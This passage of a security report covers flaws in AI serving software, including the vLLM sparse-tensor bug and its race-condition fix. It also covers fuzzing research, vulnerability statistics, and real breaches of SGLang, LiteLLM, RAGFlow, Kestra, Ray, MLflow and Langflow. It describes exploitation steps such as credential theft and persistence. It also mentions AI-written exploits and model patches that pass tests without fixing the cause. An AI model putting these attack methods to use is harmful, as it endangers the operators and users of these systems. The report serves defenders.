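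PyTorch can make this check, but the two main advisories give different versions for when it stopped doing so by default. OSV's *GHSA-mcmc-2m55-j8jj* (2026) puts the change at about version 2.0 and says it was made for speed. OSV's *CVE-2025-62164* (2025) puts it at version 2.8.0. PyTorch's 2.8.0 release notes suggest that each is right about a different operation. PyTorch had long skipped the check when a program built a sparse tensor, and in 2.8.0 it also began skipping the check when loading a sparse tensor from storage.

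The release notes list this under "Performance", among hundreds of other entries, rather than under "Backwards Incompatible Changes". A developer who read only the section on changes that could break existing programs would have missed it.

vLLM used PyTorch's loading function for embeddings sent by users. Versions from 0.10.2 were vulnerable, probably because 0.10.2 was the first release to use PyTorch 2.8.0. If so, vLLM's developers introduced the flaw by updating a dependency, without changing their own code for reading embeddings. An attacker could crash the server and possibly run code on it.

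The vLLM flaw has a severity score of 8.8, which assumes that the attacker has some basic access. Red Hat's *CVE-2025-62164* describes the same attack route as open to anyone. The two assessments probably differ because vLLM requires an API key only if the operator sets one. GCVE's *GHSA-MRW7-HF4F-83PF* (2025) shows that the advisory was published on November 20, 2025, and MITRE's *CVE-2025-62164* recorded no exploitation as of November 24.

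vLLM's developers needed three attempts to fix the problem.

| Advisory | Fixed version | Change |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | 0.11.1 | Turned the embeddings feature off by default |
| January 2026 | 0.13.0 | Added the missing check |
| August 2026 | 0.26.0 | Stopped simultaneous loads from bypassing the check |

The first fix left the flaw in place for anyone who turned the feature back on. The January advisory calls this fix "not sufficient", and Corgea's *vLLM introduced enhanced protection for CVE-2025-62164* shows that the remaining flaw received its own number, CVE-2026-56340.

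The August advisory concerned another shared resource, the setting that controls PyTorch's check for the whole process. For each tensor, vLLM saved the current setting, turned the check on, loaded the tensor, and restored the old setting. NixOS's *vLLM* explains that a single request could contain several embeddings, which vLLM loaded at the same time. One load could therefore finish and turn the check off while another was still running, and an invalid tensor could get through. OSV's *CVE-2026-73557* (2026) gives this flaw a lower score, 6.3.

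Each step in vLLM's code was correct when handling one tensor at a time. PyTorch's documentation for *check_sparse_tensor_invariants* describes a safer option that checks a single tensor, but it is available in the functions that build sparse tensors, not the one that loads them.

The same feature also conflicted with another part of vLLM. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-55514* (2026), a request containing only embeddings crashed the whole server if the model used M-RoPE, which encodes the positions of words and parts of pictures. The advisory links to a fix.

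A lockfile, which records the exact version of every package, would not have prevented the original flaw. It would have correctly recorded PyTorch 2.8.0, but not that vLLM depended on one of the older version's checks. Cesarano and Monperrus propose a kind of lockfile for AI systems that would also record what each part requires of the others. A simpler remedy is a test that sends vLLM an invalid sparse tensor and checks that this causes an error. The test would have passed with the old PyTorch and failed when the developers first tried the new one.

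### Who reviews the whole system

One person reading 200 lines an hour would need nearly 1,000 working years to get through 392 million lines, and the code would have changed long before they finished. Automated review is far faster, but it still depends on knowing what each part requires of the others, which developers often don't write down.

Even a full list of a system's parts can be hard to get. Operators usually install AI software as container images, which developers build on top of other images. As Cesarano and Monperrus note, the finished image contains the dependencies of every layer, but no single file lists them all.

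Banerjee and colleagues found that researchers also often study models, software and hardware in isolation. They argue that this makes some attacks look harder than they are, because a flaw in one layer can give an attacker the access needed to attack another layer.

Reviewers can still find flaws that cross the boundaries between components without reading all the code. Wiz found the chain of vulnerabilities in Triton by following one backend's connections to the rest of the server. The code that handles a user's request is a small part of the stack, and a reviewer can trace a request through it.

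The more serious obstacle is that reviewers tend to check only their own project's code. A reviewer at PyTorch could see that skipping the check made loading faster, but not which outside programs depended on the check. A reviewer at vLLM would have seen only a new PyTorch version number. The Triton case suggests that having a single owner does not solve this problem, since NVIDIA was responsible for both the backend and the clients' feature.

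Flaws of this kind also cause no symptoms in normal use. After the check disappeared from vLLM, every valid embedding still loaded correctly, so users had no problems to report and tests with valid data passed. Cesarano and Monperrus contrast traditional software, where a mismatch usually causes an error, with AI systems, which keep running and give slightly worse results. This contrast is too sharp, because the vLLM flaw was in ordinary software and also caused no errors with valid data.

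### Disputed responsibility

The original CVE record names vLLM as the vulnerable product, and PyTorch still leaves the check off by default. In October 2025, a few weeks before the vLLM disclosure, PyTorch published a note on the limits of weights_only. It warns that a loaded file can contain objects, such as sparse tensors, that corrupt memory later, when other code uses them. In effect, PyTorch's developers treat the check as the caller's job.

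A good argument for that position is that many programs load only tensors their own developers saved, so checking them wastes time. The library cannot determine where a file came from, but the program that calls it usually can. PyTorch's *SECURITY.md* applies similar reasoning to whole models, which it describes as programs, much as Google's security team does.

However, leaving the check to callers makes the flaw much harder to find. A flaw in a library gets one CVE and one fix, and security scanners can alert everyone who has the affected version. When the flaw is in the callers, someone has to examine each of them separately. The CVE for vLLM doesn't cover other servers that convert users' sparse tensors in the same way. If nobody has examined one of those servers, it has no CVE, so a scanner that compares installed versions with a list of CVEs won't detect the flaw.

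A warning in PyTorch's documentation has a similar weakness. It can reach developers who call PyTorch directly, but a hospital that runs vLLM has little reason to read PyTorch's notes on loading files.

Google's security team declined to treat Keras's old-format flaw as a security issue, but the flaw still received a CVE and a fix. Corgea lists a PyTorch deserialization flaw, CVE-2024-7804, with a score of 9.8 and the label "Withdrawn Advisory", but gives no reason for the withdrawal. An operator cannot tell from such an entry whether the behaviour never existed, no longer exists, or remains because the developers consider it intended. Even less is on record about the bugs found by Stevens and colleagues that maintainers marked "WONTFIX", because most of them never received a CVE number.

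Treating every dangerous function as a vulnerability would not help either. Python's eval is supposed to run code, and a CVE for it would only make real flaws harder to spot. Maintainers can fairly call behaviour intended when the function cannot do its job without it and the caller has chosen to use it. Their case is much weaker when they remove a protection that callers already had. PyTorch could have kept the check for loaded tensors and let programs that trust their files turn it off. Loading would have been slower by default, but forgetting about the setting would not have left a program vulnerable.

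### When modularity makes systems safer

Dividing a system into parts also has security benefits. Operators can isolate a risky part, specialists can review it separately, and developers can replace it without rewriting the rest. A single program of the same size would have just as many internal assumptions but fewer obvious places to check them.

Isolation works if the connection between the parts is narrow and the receiving side checks what arrives. Triton ran the model's code in a separate process, but this gave little protection against this attack because the two processes shared memory that outsiders could write to. A decoder that can only return a picture of a stated size is much easier to contain, because the server can check the size before using the picture.

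Reviewing a component on its own works best when the component has a clear, limited job. Auditors could examine safetensors because the format does little more than store numbers. Reviewing only PyTorch's loading function would have been less useful to vLLM, because the function did what its developers intended and the out-of-bounds write happened later, when vLLM converted the tensor.

Quick replacement of parts is probably the greatest benefit of modular design. Meta removed pickle from Llama Stack's messages within two weeks of Oligo's report, and applications built on the framework only had to update. This works when the new part preserves all the behavior that other parts rely on, including undocumented behavior. PyTorch 2.8.0 did not, so a routine update that should have kept vLLM's users safe exposed them to a new attack. Operators still have to install updates promptly, because old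 versions contain flaws that attackers can read about. The developers who combine the parts can make updates safer by testing each new version with malformed input as well as valid requests before release.

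## Methods for finding flaws, and what they have found

A developer who writes malformed test inputs by hand covers only the mistakes that come to mind. A fuzzer generates inputs that nobody would think of, but it needs ways to choose what to try next and to tell when the program has failed, and neural networks make both difficult.

### Why coverage gives little guidance

Most general-purpose fuzzers are guided by coverage, a record of which parts of a program's code have run. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Coverage-Guided Fuzzing for Testing Deep Learning Library APIs* (Qin, Naziri and colleagues, 2025) describes how they work. The fuzzer keeps a queue of inputs, each stored as a sequence of bytes. It takes one, changes some of the bytes and runs the program on the result. If the program takes a branch that no earlier input had reached, the fuzzer adds the new input to the queue so that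 it can change it further. This works well on an image decoder, where one change can produce a valid header, another can turn on compression, and a third can reach the code that unpacks the palette.

Xiao and colleagues found that a trained network has few branches that depend on its input, because it does the same multiplications and additions in the same order for a cat, a dog or random noise. After the first few pictures, the fuzzer records no new coverage, so it cannot use coverage to choose which picture to modify next.

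Coverage also misses faults that depend on a particular value. Suppose a routine divides an image's width by a step size. Steps of 2, 1 and 0 all reach the same division, but only 0 crashes the program. Once a fuzzer has tried 2, that line is covered, and trying values closer to 0 does not increase coverage. Deng, Meng and colleagues (2023), in *Differential Testing of Cross Deep Learning Framework APIs*, cite this weakness as a reason to look for other ways to guide fuzzers.

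A single library function is a better target than a whole network because it branches on the type and shape of its input. But random bytes rarely form valid arguments. Matrix multiplication, for example, requires certain dimensions of its two tensors to match, so most random inputs fail the first checks and never reach the arithmetic.

Qin and colleagues' tool, FlashFuzz, gets around this with a harness, a small program that turns the fuzzer's bytes into arguments. A language model writes the harness from the function's documentation, a template and helper routines. In a typical harness, the first byte selects the type of number, the second sets the number of dimensions, and the rest supply the sizes and values. Almost any sequence of bytes then becomes a valid tensor. FlashFuzz produced working harnesses for 1,151 PyTorch functions and 662 TensorFlow functions, and it reached two to three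 times as much code as three specialised fuzzers that did not use coverage. Coverage is therefore a useful guide for testing individual functions, as long as most of the inputs are valid, even though it is a poor guide for testing a whole network.

### Recognising a wrong number

A test oracle is a rule for deciding whether a program's output is correct. Crashes hardly need one, because the operating system reports them. Sanitizers, which add memory checks to a compiled program, also catch many bad reads and writes that would otherwise go unnoticed. But if a function returns 0.731 when the right answer is 0.713, a tester can't detect the error from the output alone.

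Differential testing compares two implementations of the same function, such as the versions for the main processor and the GPU, or the versions in two frameworks. For an input x and implementations f and g, the test passes if

‖f(x) − g(x)‖ ≤ ε,

where the left side is the distance between the two results and ε is a tolerance. Deng and colleagues usually set ε to 0.0001. Metamorphic testing instead uses a known relation between results. Doubling every number in a list should double its sum, for example, so a tester can check a summing function without knowing the correct sum.

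These rules can raise false alarms. Deng and colleagues mention an operation that one device computes as a × b / N and another as a / N × b. The formulas are mathematically equivalent, but the largest number in 16-bit arithmetic is 65,504. If a, b and N are all 300, multiplying first produces 90,000, which overflows to infinity, while dividing first correctly gives 300. Smaller differences are normal, and developers may reasonably accept them. PyTorch's developers rejected four of FlashFuzz's reports because the function behaved as documented or because the two devices' results were close enough. Differential testing also misses any error that both implementations share.

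### IvySyn and the route from Python

Christou, Jin and colleagues (2023), in *IvySyn*, avoided the oracle problem by looking only for crashes. They tested native kernels, the compiled C++ routines behind a framework's Python functions, and then checked whether a Python program could cause the same crash. IvySyn works in four steps:

1. It finds the kernels in the framework's source code and wraps each one in fuzzing code.
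2. It runs the framework's own tests. When a test reaches a kernel, the wrapper takes over and calls the kernel repeatedly with altered arguments. The test has already set up everything else the kernel needs.
3. It alters each argument according to its type. A tensor stays a tensor but may become empty, contain extreme values or have unusual dimensions. The team chose these changes after studying about 240 earlier TensorFlow CVEs.
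4. After a crash, it looks up the Python function that leads to the kernel, translates the arguments, writes a short Python program and runs it.

The last step separates faults that a framework's users can trigger from those that only its internal code can reach. The table shows how many remained at each stage.

| Stage | TensorFlow | PyTorch | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernels fuzzed | 412 | 747 | 1,159 |
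| Kernels that crashed | 103 | 81 | 184 |
| Crashes reproduced from Python | 86 | 49 | 135 |
| Reproduced crashes that could expose or corrupt memory | 8 | 19 | 27 |

The frameworks' developers fixed 61 vulnerabilities and assigned 39 CVE numbers. Of the 27 most serious crashes, 22 were caused by invalid memory reads and five by invalid writes. Nearly all the other reproduced crashes could only stop the program, although Christou and colleagues could not analyse four in GPU code.

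An attacker can't necessarily use all 27 faults to break into a server. Someone who can run Python on a machine can already do more damage than most of these faults allow. A remote attacker needs an application that passes outsiders' data to the faulty function without first rejecting it, and the team did not look for such applications or build complete exploits. vLLM was one such application, because it passed clients' sparse tensors to PyTorch.

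Christou and colleagues also compared IvySyn, which ignores coverage, with Google's coverage-guided fuzzer Atheris. On 308 TensorFlow kernels, IvySyn found 80 crashes and Atheris found 47, or 64 when given IvySyn's type information. They concluded that coverage rarely helped. FlashFuzz later succeeded using coverage, but it tested the C++ code directly, which is much faster than going through Python. Well-formed input was important in both studies. When Qin and colleagues left out the helper routines that build tensors, the number of crashes FlashFuzz found in a sample of functions fell from nine to zero in TensorFlow and from two to zero in PyTorch.

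### Comparing frameworks and tracing data

Deng and colleagues' tool, TensorScope, looks for crashes and wrong results by comparing six frameworks. It identifies which functions should agree by using the rules in existing converters, which translate models from one framework to another. Some functions correspond to a combination of several others. For example, TensorFlow's function for adjusting a picture's contrast matches a sequence of additions, multiplications, subtractions and averages in ONNX.

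TensorScope then uses static analysis, which examines code without running it, to collect the conditions that each function places on its arguments. If both functions accept an input, TensorScope can compare their results. If only one accepts it, the input probably lies near a limit that the two teams handled differently, so it is a good place to look for errors. When a function rejects an input with an error message, TensorScope uses the message to correct its list of conditions.

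The tool covered 1,658 functions and found 257 bugs, 230 of them new. Developers acknowledged all of them, but only eight received CVE numbers. The bugs comprised 177 crashes and 80 inconsistent results, of which 46 were losses of precision. To test whether such inconsistencies matter in practice, the team applied faulty conversions to three real models, which reduced their accuracy by 2.3% to 3.5%. The drop is small compared with the effect of overwriting weights, but a user might dismiss it as a normal result of conversion.

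Static analysis can also follow data through a program. ACETest, an earlier tool that Qin and colleagues describe, starts from the code that reports errors and traces backwards to the arguments a user controls. A solver, which finds values that satisfy a set of conditions, then generates inputs that pass the checks. LLMSmith also worked backwards, tracing calls from functions such as `eval` to those that application developers use.

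Static analysis that traced every possible path through a framework would take too much computation, and partial tracing leads to errors. About 7% of the conditions that TensorScope extracted were redundant or impossible to satisfy, and it missed others because the checks were far from the functions they protected. FlashFuzz found five more crashes than ACETest in PyTorch and 18 more in TensorFlow. Static analysis therefore seems most useful for finding short routes to an obviously dangerous function, or for helping a fuzzer generate valid input.

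### The newest fuzzers

Qin and colleagues ran FlashFuzz for eight hours on each function and found 42 new bugs, 20 in PyTorch and 22 in TensorFlow. Developers had fixed eight of them by the time the paper appeared. Some other crashes were false alarms that occurred in the C++ code but not when the team tried to reproduce them from Python, because the Python layer made extra checks.

One of the 42 bugs was in a PyTorch function that lists the combinations of items in a tensor. To choose r items from n, it built all nʳ ordered selections, then discarded most of them. To get the 120 combinations of 3 items from 10, for example, it built 1,000 selections, and the gap widens quickly for larger numbers. The function ran out of memory or hung, so users could cause a denial of service in a service that let them choose both n and r.

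*May the Feedback Be with You!* (2025) describes FUEL, in which a language model uses the results of earlier tests to write new ones. FUEL found 104 bugs, of which developers confirmed 93, fixed 53 and rejected five. The bugs include CVE-2025-46148, a wrong numerical result in PyTorch that developers fixed quickly, and CVE-2025-55559, which allowed denial of service in TensorFlow. TensorFlow's developers had not yet fixed any of the six bugs FUEL found there. The CVE for a wrong numerical result is encouraging, since maintainers declined to fix several such bugs that Stevens and colleagues reported in 2017.

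*GPU-Fuzz* (2026) varied the parameters of individual operations and found 13 new bugs in PyTorch, TensorFlow and PaddlePaddle, most of them memory errors that did not cause a crash. Developers had acknowledged several of them. The result makes the exploitable GPU errors that Guo and colleagues assumed look more likely, although attackers cannot necessarily exploit a silent memory error. *LLM-Powered Silent Bug Fuzzing in Deep Learning Libraries* (2026) uses a language model to apply the patterns of known bugs to other functions, and reports CVEs in three libraries.

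All of these tools test functions or small programs, so they complement GRIEF, which tests a whole server's traffic.

### What the records count

In *On Security Weaknesses and Vulnerabilities in Deep Learning Systems*, Lai, Chen and colleagues (2024) counted 3,049 vulnerabilities in five AI frameworks up to January 2023, the largest such count. Only 443 were official CVEs. The team found the rest by searching the projects' code changes for words such as "crash", "overflow" and "unsafe" and reviewing the matches by hand. The table compares the totals with the amount of C, C++ and Python code in each project.

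| Project | Vulnerabilities | Lines of code | Vulnerabilities per 100,000 lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| TensorFlow | 2,154 | 2.95 million | 73 |
| OpenCV | 563 | 1.41 million | 40 |
| PyTorch | 217 | 1.99 million | 11 |
| Caffe | 70 | 0.07 million | 105 |
| Keras | 45 | 0.19 million | 23 |

The table lists nearly seven times as many flaws for TensorFlow as for PyTorch, probably because TensorFlow's were easier to count rather than because its code is that much more dangerous. TensorFlow was the only one of the five projects that published its own security advisories, and Lai and colleagues used those advisories to refine their search terms. The terms therefore suited the way TensorFlow's developers described flaws. PyTorch's developers may have fixed similar errors without using any of those words.

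The method also affects which type of flaw appears most common. For *Characterizing and Understanding Software Security Vulnerabilities in Machine Learning Libraries*, Shiri Harzevili, Shin and colleagues searched code changes made to seven numerical libraries up to September 2021 and identified 683 vulnerabilities. Poor memory management accounted for 33%, numerical errors such as integer overflow for 28.9%, and buffer errors for 14%. Only 36 had CVE numbers, all in TensorFlow.

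Public advisories for language-model software show a very different mix of weaknesses. Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild*, collected 295 GitHub advisories from January 2025 to January 2026 that mentioned language models or related products. Code injection was the most common weakness, with 24 cases, followed by command injection and unsafe deserialization with 22 each. Each is a small share of the total because the advisories covered 99 types of weakness. The two studies are compatible, since numerical libraries consist largely of compiled code that handles arrays, whereas many language-model packages are written in Python or JavaScript and pass text to interpreters.

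Shifat and colleagues found no coding weakness specific to language models. This supports the view that familiar security practices still apply, but the result depends partly on the catalogue they used, which classifies errors in code. If a model follows instructions hidden in a web page and the application then runs a command, the flaw is classified as command injection, which leaves out the model's role. When the team classified 100 of the advisories by how an attack would work, 18 involved prompt injection and 20 involved giving a model too much power to act. The keyword search was also imprecise, and 35 of the 295 advisories concerned software unrelated to language models.

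Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A First Look at Bugs in LLM Inference Engines*, read 929 reports of bugs, whether or not they affected security, from llama.cpp, vLLM, DeepSpeed, MLC-LLM and TensorRT-LLM. About 65% of the bugs caused crashes. The rest mostly caused wrong output, broken features, poor performance or hangs, so a fuzzer that detects only crashes would miss more than a third of the bugs.

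In 102 cases the model's text itself was wrong, and Liu and colleagues identified five signs of this that a tester could check automatically:

- Garbled characters (36%)
- Meaningless text (20%)
- Answers that changed between systems even with random choices turned off (17%)
- Answers of an abnormal length (15%)
- Repeated text (13%)

A reader would also easily notice four of these signs. A fluent but wrong answer, such as the miscounted baby outfits, shows none of them, so a tester would have to compare it with another run.

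Only 12 of the 929 bugs were silent errors, probably because the study relied on problems that users had noticed and reported. The share of bugs in a component also doesn't show how useful that component is to attackers. Errors in handling input and output made up only 4% of the causes, but this code is the first to receive untrusted data. Nearly 15% of the bugs occurred during installation, when an outside attacker usually has no way to interfere.

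None of these counts can rank projects by safety. A project can have many CVEs because its code is poor, because researchers study it closely, or because its maintainers report flaws honestly. The IvySyn paper acknowledges that its methods, which were designed around earlier bug reports from TensorFlow and PyTorch, might favour bugs in those two projects. Operators can learn more from how quickly a project fixes reported flaws.

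### AI bug finding, for defenders and attackers

Efforts to find flaws have recently grown very quickly. *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899* (Heelan, 2025) described finding a previously unknown flaw in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, by sending code to OpenAI's o3 model without any additional tools. *AI Agents Got Root on Linux via 948 Kernel Flaws* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that by November 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model had found 948 kernel flaws and written a working exploit for each, at about $1,280 per flaw. Each exploit let a program already running on the machine take full control of it.

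TechSpot (2026) reports that the number of CVEs fixed in each Linux release rose from about 500 to nearly 2,000 as AI systems reported more flaws. The counts for AI frameworks and inference servers may rise similarly, and the increase would mostly be due to more searching.

Defenders have some advantages over attackers. They can search their code before releasing it, they know what it is supposed to do, and one fix can protect every user who installs it. As maintainers remove flaws, attackers have fewer left to find. Cheap searching also helps small projects that cannot afford a security team. Fadilpašić (2026) reports in *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel security issues* that OpenAI's model also produced patches. But a third of the flaws had already come up in public discussions, where attackers could have read about them.

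Attackers need only one flaw that an operator has not fixed. *AI Framework Autonomously Weaponized Flaws in Real Attacks, Google Says* (Arghire, 2026) reports that Google has seen state-backed groups and criminals use teams of AI agents to speed up real intrusions. Anthropic found that its Mythos Preview model could write working exploits for known flaws that many users had not yet patched. A fix draws attention to the flaw, so it can increase the danger for anyone who is slow to install it.

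Repair is currently the main bottleneck. More than 99% of the vulnerabilities Mythos Preview had found were still unpatched when Anthropic described its results. Red Hat calls discovery "only half the battle", since someone must still confirm that each report is real, decide how urgent it is and fix the bug. Qin and colleagues spent 10 to 30 minutes checking each likely bug. At that rate, one person would need between four and twelve working weeks to check 948 reports. A working exploit makes a bug much quicker to confirm, but does not necessarily make it easier to fix.

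AI can help with repairs, though less reliably so far. In 2026, for *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to fix six serious, complex vulnerabilities. Few of the patches closed every known route of attack without changing how the program behaved. Some fixed only part of the problem, and others passed the tests without removing the cause. The team deliberately chose difficult cases, and later models may do better. A patch that only appears to work can be worse than none, because it leads people to stop looking.

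AI bug finding should help defenders more where maintainers respond quickly and users update automatically. Much AI software does not meet these conditions. Reports to SGLang went unanswered, for example, and users were slow to adopt the Transformers fix. Attackers probably have the advantage over operators of such software for now. Researchers can reduce that advantage by sending maintainers a test that reproduces each flaw and a human-reviewed fix, instead of a long list of unconfirmed reports.

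## Breaches of AI servers and the limits of containment

Researchers demonstrated most of the flaws described so far on their own machines, which proves that the attacks are possible but not that anyone has used them against a real service. Several break-ins had also been confirmed by late 2026. Public accounts of them give a fair idea of what the attackers wanted and how far they got once their code was running.

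### The NEAR AI breach

NEAR AI runs language models on servers with hardware meant to keep customers' requests private even from the company. On November 8, 2026, an attacker exploited a flaw in SGLang and ran code on one of these servers. According to NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026), published the next day, the attacker also got into the company's wider infrastructure. The intruder got as far as a system supporting Private Chat, a service NEAR AI had earlier marked for retirement, and an old installation of AI agents that ran outside the protected hardware.

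| Data | What NEAR AI has established |
|---|---|
| Names and email addresses of about 100 users, with plan and balance details for some | The attacker downloaded them |
| Chat history, settings and logs of 18 agents | The attacker retrieved them |
| API keys of two cloud customers | The keys appeared in logs, and the company revoked them |
| Requests running on the server on November 8, including confidential ones | The attacker could have read them |
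| Stored Private Chat conversations and uploaded files | No sign of access |

An intruder who reads requests in a server's memory may leave no record of which ones they read, so NEAR AI may never learn how many confidential requests leaked. The Hacker News' *SGLang RCE Exploit Breaches NEAR AI, Steals Data From 18 Agents* (2026) reports that the browser maker Brave runs some of its assistant's chats on NEAR AI's protected hardware. NEAR AI had not said whether the affected server handled any of those chats.

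The company revoked all sessions and administrators' credentials, replaced the agents' tokens, took Private Chat offline and patched SGLang on every inference server. It says it completed a full forensic review, but it also describes its findings as those of the investigation "to date". One day is very little time for such a review, so the confirmed numbers are best read as minimums.

By November 10, NEAR AI had not given a CVE number, named the affected versions of SGLang, or said whether the project had released a fix. At least two published flaws could have allowed a similar attack. In CVE-2026-15969, which CERT/CC (2026) described in July, a request to load an adapter could get malicious pickle data past an incomplete denylist. The other, which OffSeq listed in October, is the debugging filter that passed text to eval. No public source connects either flaw to the breach. The attacker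 may have used a new flaw, because NEAR AI reported the flaw behind the breach to SGLang's developers, which would have been less necessary if it were already public. Until someone publishes the details, other operators of SGLang cannot tell whether they are exposed to the same attack.

NEAR AI also has not explained how control of one inference server gave access to the rest of its infrastructure. An inference server has to receive prompts and return answers, but it has no obvious need for access to customers' account details.

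### Gateways and workflow tools

Many companies use models from several providers and put a gateway between those models and their own applications. LiteLLM, a popular open-source gateway, holds the company's API keys for each provider and issues its own "virtual" keys to the applications, so an attacker who takes it over can get many credentials at once.

Microsoft (2026) investigated break-ins at a LiteLLM gateway and at installations of RAGFlow, which lets a language model search a collection of documents before it answers, and Kestra, which runs automated sequences of tasks. Microsoft concluded with high confidence that the attackers got in through network-exposed parts of these programs, but it was not equally sure of the exact flaw in each case.

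| Software | Likely flaw | What the attackers did |
|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM | CVE-2026-42271, probably combined with CVE-2026-48710 | Stole provider keys and database records, prepared the machine to mine cryptocurrency |
| RAGFlow | Unknown, with several published candidates | Intercepted provider keys as users entered them |
| Kestra | CVE-2026-49869 (high confidence) | Read secrets from other containers, mined cryptocurrency |

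The suspected LiteLLM attack relied on flaws in two projects. LiteLLM had a feature for testing connections to outside tools, which a logged-in user could abuse to run commands. Starlette, a web library that LiteLLM uses, checked one field of incoming requests incorrectly, which let people skip the login in some configurations. An operator who looked only at the LiteLLM flaw could have concluded that an attacker needed an account.

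Once inside, the attackers read the gateway's environment variables, the named settings that a program receives when it starts. These included the provider keys and the address and password of the gateway's database. The attackers used the address and password to copy the database's tables of models and virtual keys. They also removed other groups' mining software from the machine's schedule, evidently expecting to find competitors there.

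The RAGFlow attackers were more discreet. They first made the server fetch a web address they controlled, which confirmed that it would send requests for them. Several days later they ran code on it and changed the program's start-up files so that RAGFlow sent them a copy of each provider key a user configured. Their code suppressed its own errors, and RAGFlow kept working. Microsoft found no mining software in this case.

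Kestra is built to run commands, so the attackers did not need to inject code in the usual sense. After bypassing the login, they only had to define a new task.

Microsoft does not name the victims or estimate how many other organisations suffered similar attacks. Decoy servers provide some evidence that the attacks were not isolated. eSecurity Planet's *Wiz Finds Active LiteLLM and MCP Attacks Targeting AI Infrastructure* (2026) reports that decoys run by Wiz attracted credential theft, mining and command execution.

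Attackers have also reached LiteLLM's users through the software itself. Martin (2026), in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*, reports that in May the company accidentally published a file containing a key to an internal tool. It removed the file but did not revoke the key. In October an attacker used the key to take control of LiteLLM's code repositories and release version 1.107.0, which stole credentials. The malicious code ran whenever Python started on an infected machine, even to run an unrelated program.

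That version was available for about two hours. Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads, or roughly 400 a minute, so automated systems probably made most of them. No affected organisation had publicly confirmed a breach by October 26, but attackers were already testing stolen cloud credentials to see which AI models they could use at the victims' expense.

### ShadowRay

Ray is a framework that spreads Python programs over many machines, often to train or run models. Its job interface ran whatever code it received without requiring a login. This behaviour was assigned CVE-2023-48022 in 2023. Anyscale, the company behind Ray, disputed that it was a vulnerability, because it had instructed operators in the documentation to keep Ray inside a trusted network.

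In March 2024 the security company Oligo reported that attackers had been submitting their own jobs to exposed Ray clusters. It named the campaign ShadowRay. The attackers used the machines to mine cryptocurrency, for which they were attractive because many had expensive GPUs. The attackers could also take database passwords, cloud credentials and tokens for services such as OpenAI and Hugging Face.

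Oligo described a second campaign in November 2025, in which the attackers used Ray's own scheduling features to turn clusters into a mining network that spread itself from machine to machine. Oligo counted more than 230,000 Ray servers reachable from the internet, but the number compromised is unknown.

Anyscale was right that Ray worked as designed, but the dispute over the CVE left operators worse off. Some security scanners skip disputed CVEs, and no update removed the behaviour. Ray 2.52.0 eventually added an optional access token, which protects only operators who turn it on.

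GajShield describes a separate flaw, CVE-2025-62593, that let a malicious website or advertisement reach Ray through a developer's browser, even when Ray ran on the developer's own computer or inside a private network. Version 2.52.0 fixed the flaw, and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) has since listed it as exploited.

### CISA's list of exploited flaws

CISA publishes a catalogue of vulnerabilities for which it has evidence of exploitation. A listing is much stronger evidence of danger than a high CVSS score, although it usually doesn't include the number of victims.

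An August 2026 entry in CISA's catalog of exploited vulnerabilities concerns MLflow, a tool for recording machine-learning experiments and managing models. *U.S. CISA adds an MLflow flaw to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalog* (Paganini, 2026) describes a server-side request forgery, which lets an attacker make a server send web requests on the attacker's behalf. Exploiting it required no login, and it affected versions before 3.15.0. *MLflow Vulnerability Exploited for Cloud Credential Theft* (Arghire, 2026) reports that hackers used the flaw to steal credentials and secrets.

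Such theft is fairly easy on cloud machines because they can usually obtain temporary credentials from an internal web address that outsiders cannot reach. If MLflow sends a request to that address and returns the reply, the attacker gets the credentials without running any code on the server.

CISA has repeatedly added flaws in Langflow, a visual tool for building language-model applications, to its list of actively exploited vulnerabilities. ThaiCERT's *CISA Adds Actively Exploited Langflow, N-central, and Apache Tomcat Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes CVE-2026-9198, which let attackers without an account run code by combining several functions of Langflow's web interface. It affected versions 1.0.0 through 1.10.0. ThaiCERT's *CISA Adds Four Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities in Adobe ColdFusion, Joomla, and Langflow* (2026) reports that CISA had listed another Langflow flaw, CVE-2026-55255,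 a month earlier. The attackers' goals in 2026 are unclear. In 2025, the security company Trend Micro found that attackers had used the flaw in Langflow's code-checking endpoint to install Flodrix, software that makes infected machines flood other sites with traffic.

ThaiCERT's *CISA Adds BerriAI LiteLLM and Check Point Security Gateway Vulnerabilities* reports that CISA listed the LiteLLM command flaw in June 2026. eSecurity Planet's *CISA Adds 7 Exploited Flaws as Attackers Target AI Infrastructure* (2026) reports that CISA added flaws in LiteLLM, Kestra and Starlette in early September. In November CISA listed a flaw in MONAI Label, a tool for annotating medical images. The flaw let anyone who could reach the server write files anywhere on it. Suriq's *MONAI Label CVE-2026-133968* (2026) advises users of versions up to 0.8.5 to upgrade to 0.8.8.

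CISA lists only flaws that have CVE numbers, so an unnumbered flaw like the one reported at NEAR AI cannot appear on its list. An attack that leaves no trace will not lead to a listing either. An operator can reasonably fix listed flaws first, but should not treat unlisted ones as safe.

### How soon attacks follow disclosure

The most direct evidence comes from decoys run by Zenity Labs, which recorded hundreds of attempts to exploit LiteLLM on the day its developers patched a remote code execution flaw, according to Expert Insights' *Attackers Exploit Enterprise AI Infrastructure To Launch Cyber Attacks* (2026). Some attackers were therefore ready within hours. The number of real gateways compromised that day can't be inferred from these attempts, because the decoys were set up to attract attacks.

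CISA's dates are less precise because it may list a flaw long after the first attack. Langflow 1.3.0 fixed the code-checking endpoint on March 31, 2025, and CISA listed the flaw on May 5, so attacks began at most five weeks after the fix and possibly before it.

Some attacks begin before the flaw they exploit is disclosed. Oligo traced signs of ShadowRay back to September 2023, about two months before the Ray flaw became public. If the SGLang flaw at NEAR AI was previously unknown, no other operator had a patch to install.

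Even a careful operator may need a day or more to test and install an update. Until then, the damage from a breach depends on what the attacker's code can reach from inside the server.

### Privileges and separate processes

Code that runs inside a server can do whatever the server's process is allowed to do. The easiest limit to apply is to run the server under an account with few rights, which does not slow the model. In the LiteLLM break-in, the attackers loaded a Linux kernel module that lets cryptocurrency mining software tune the processor. Loading it requires administrative rights, so a restricted account would have prevented this step, though the attackers could still have mined more slowly.

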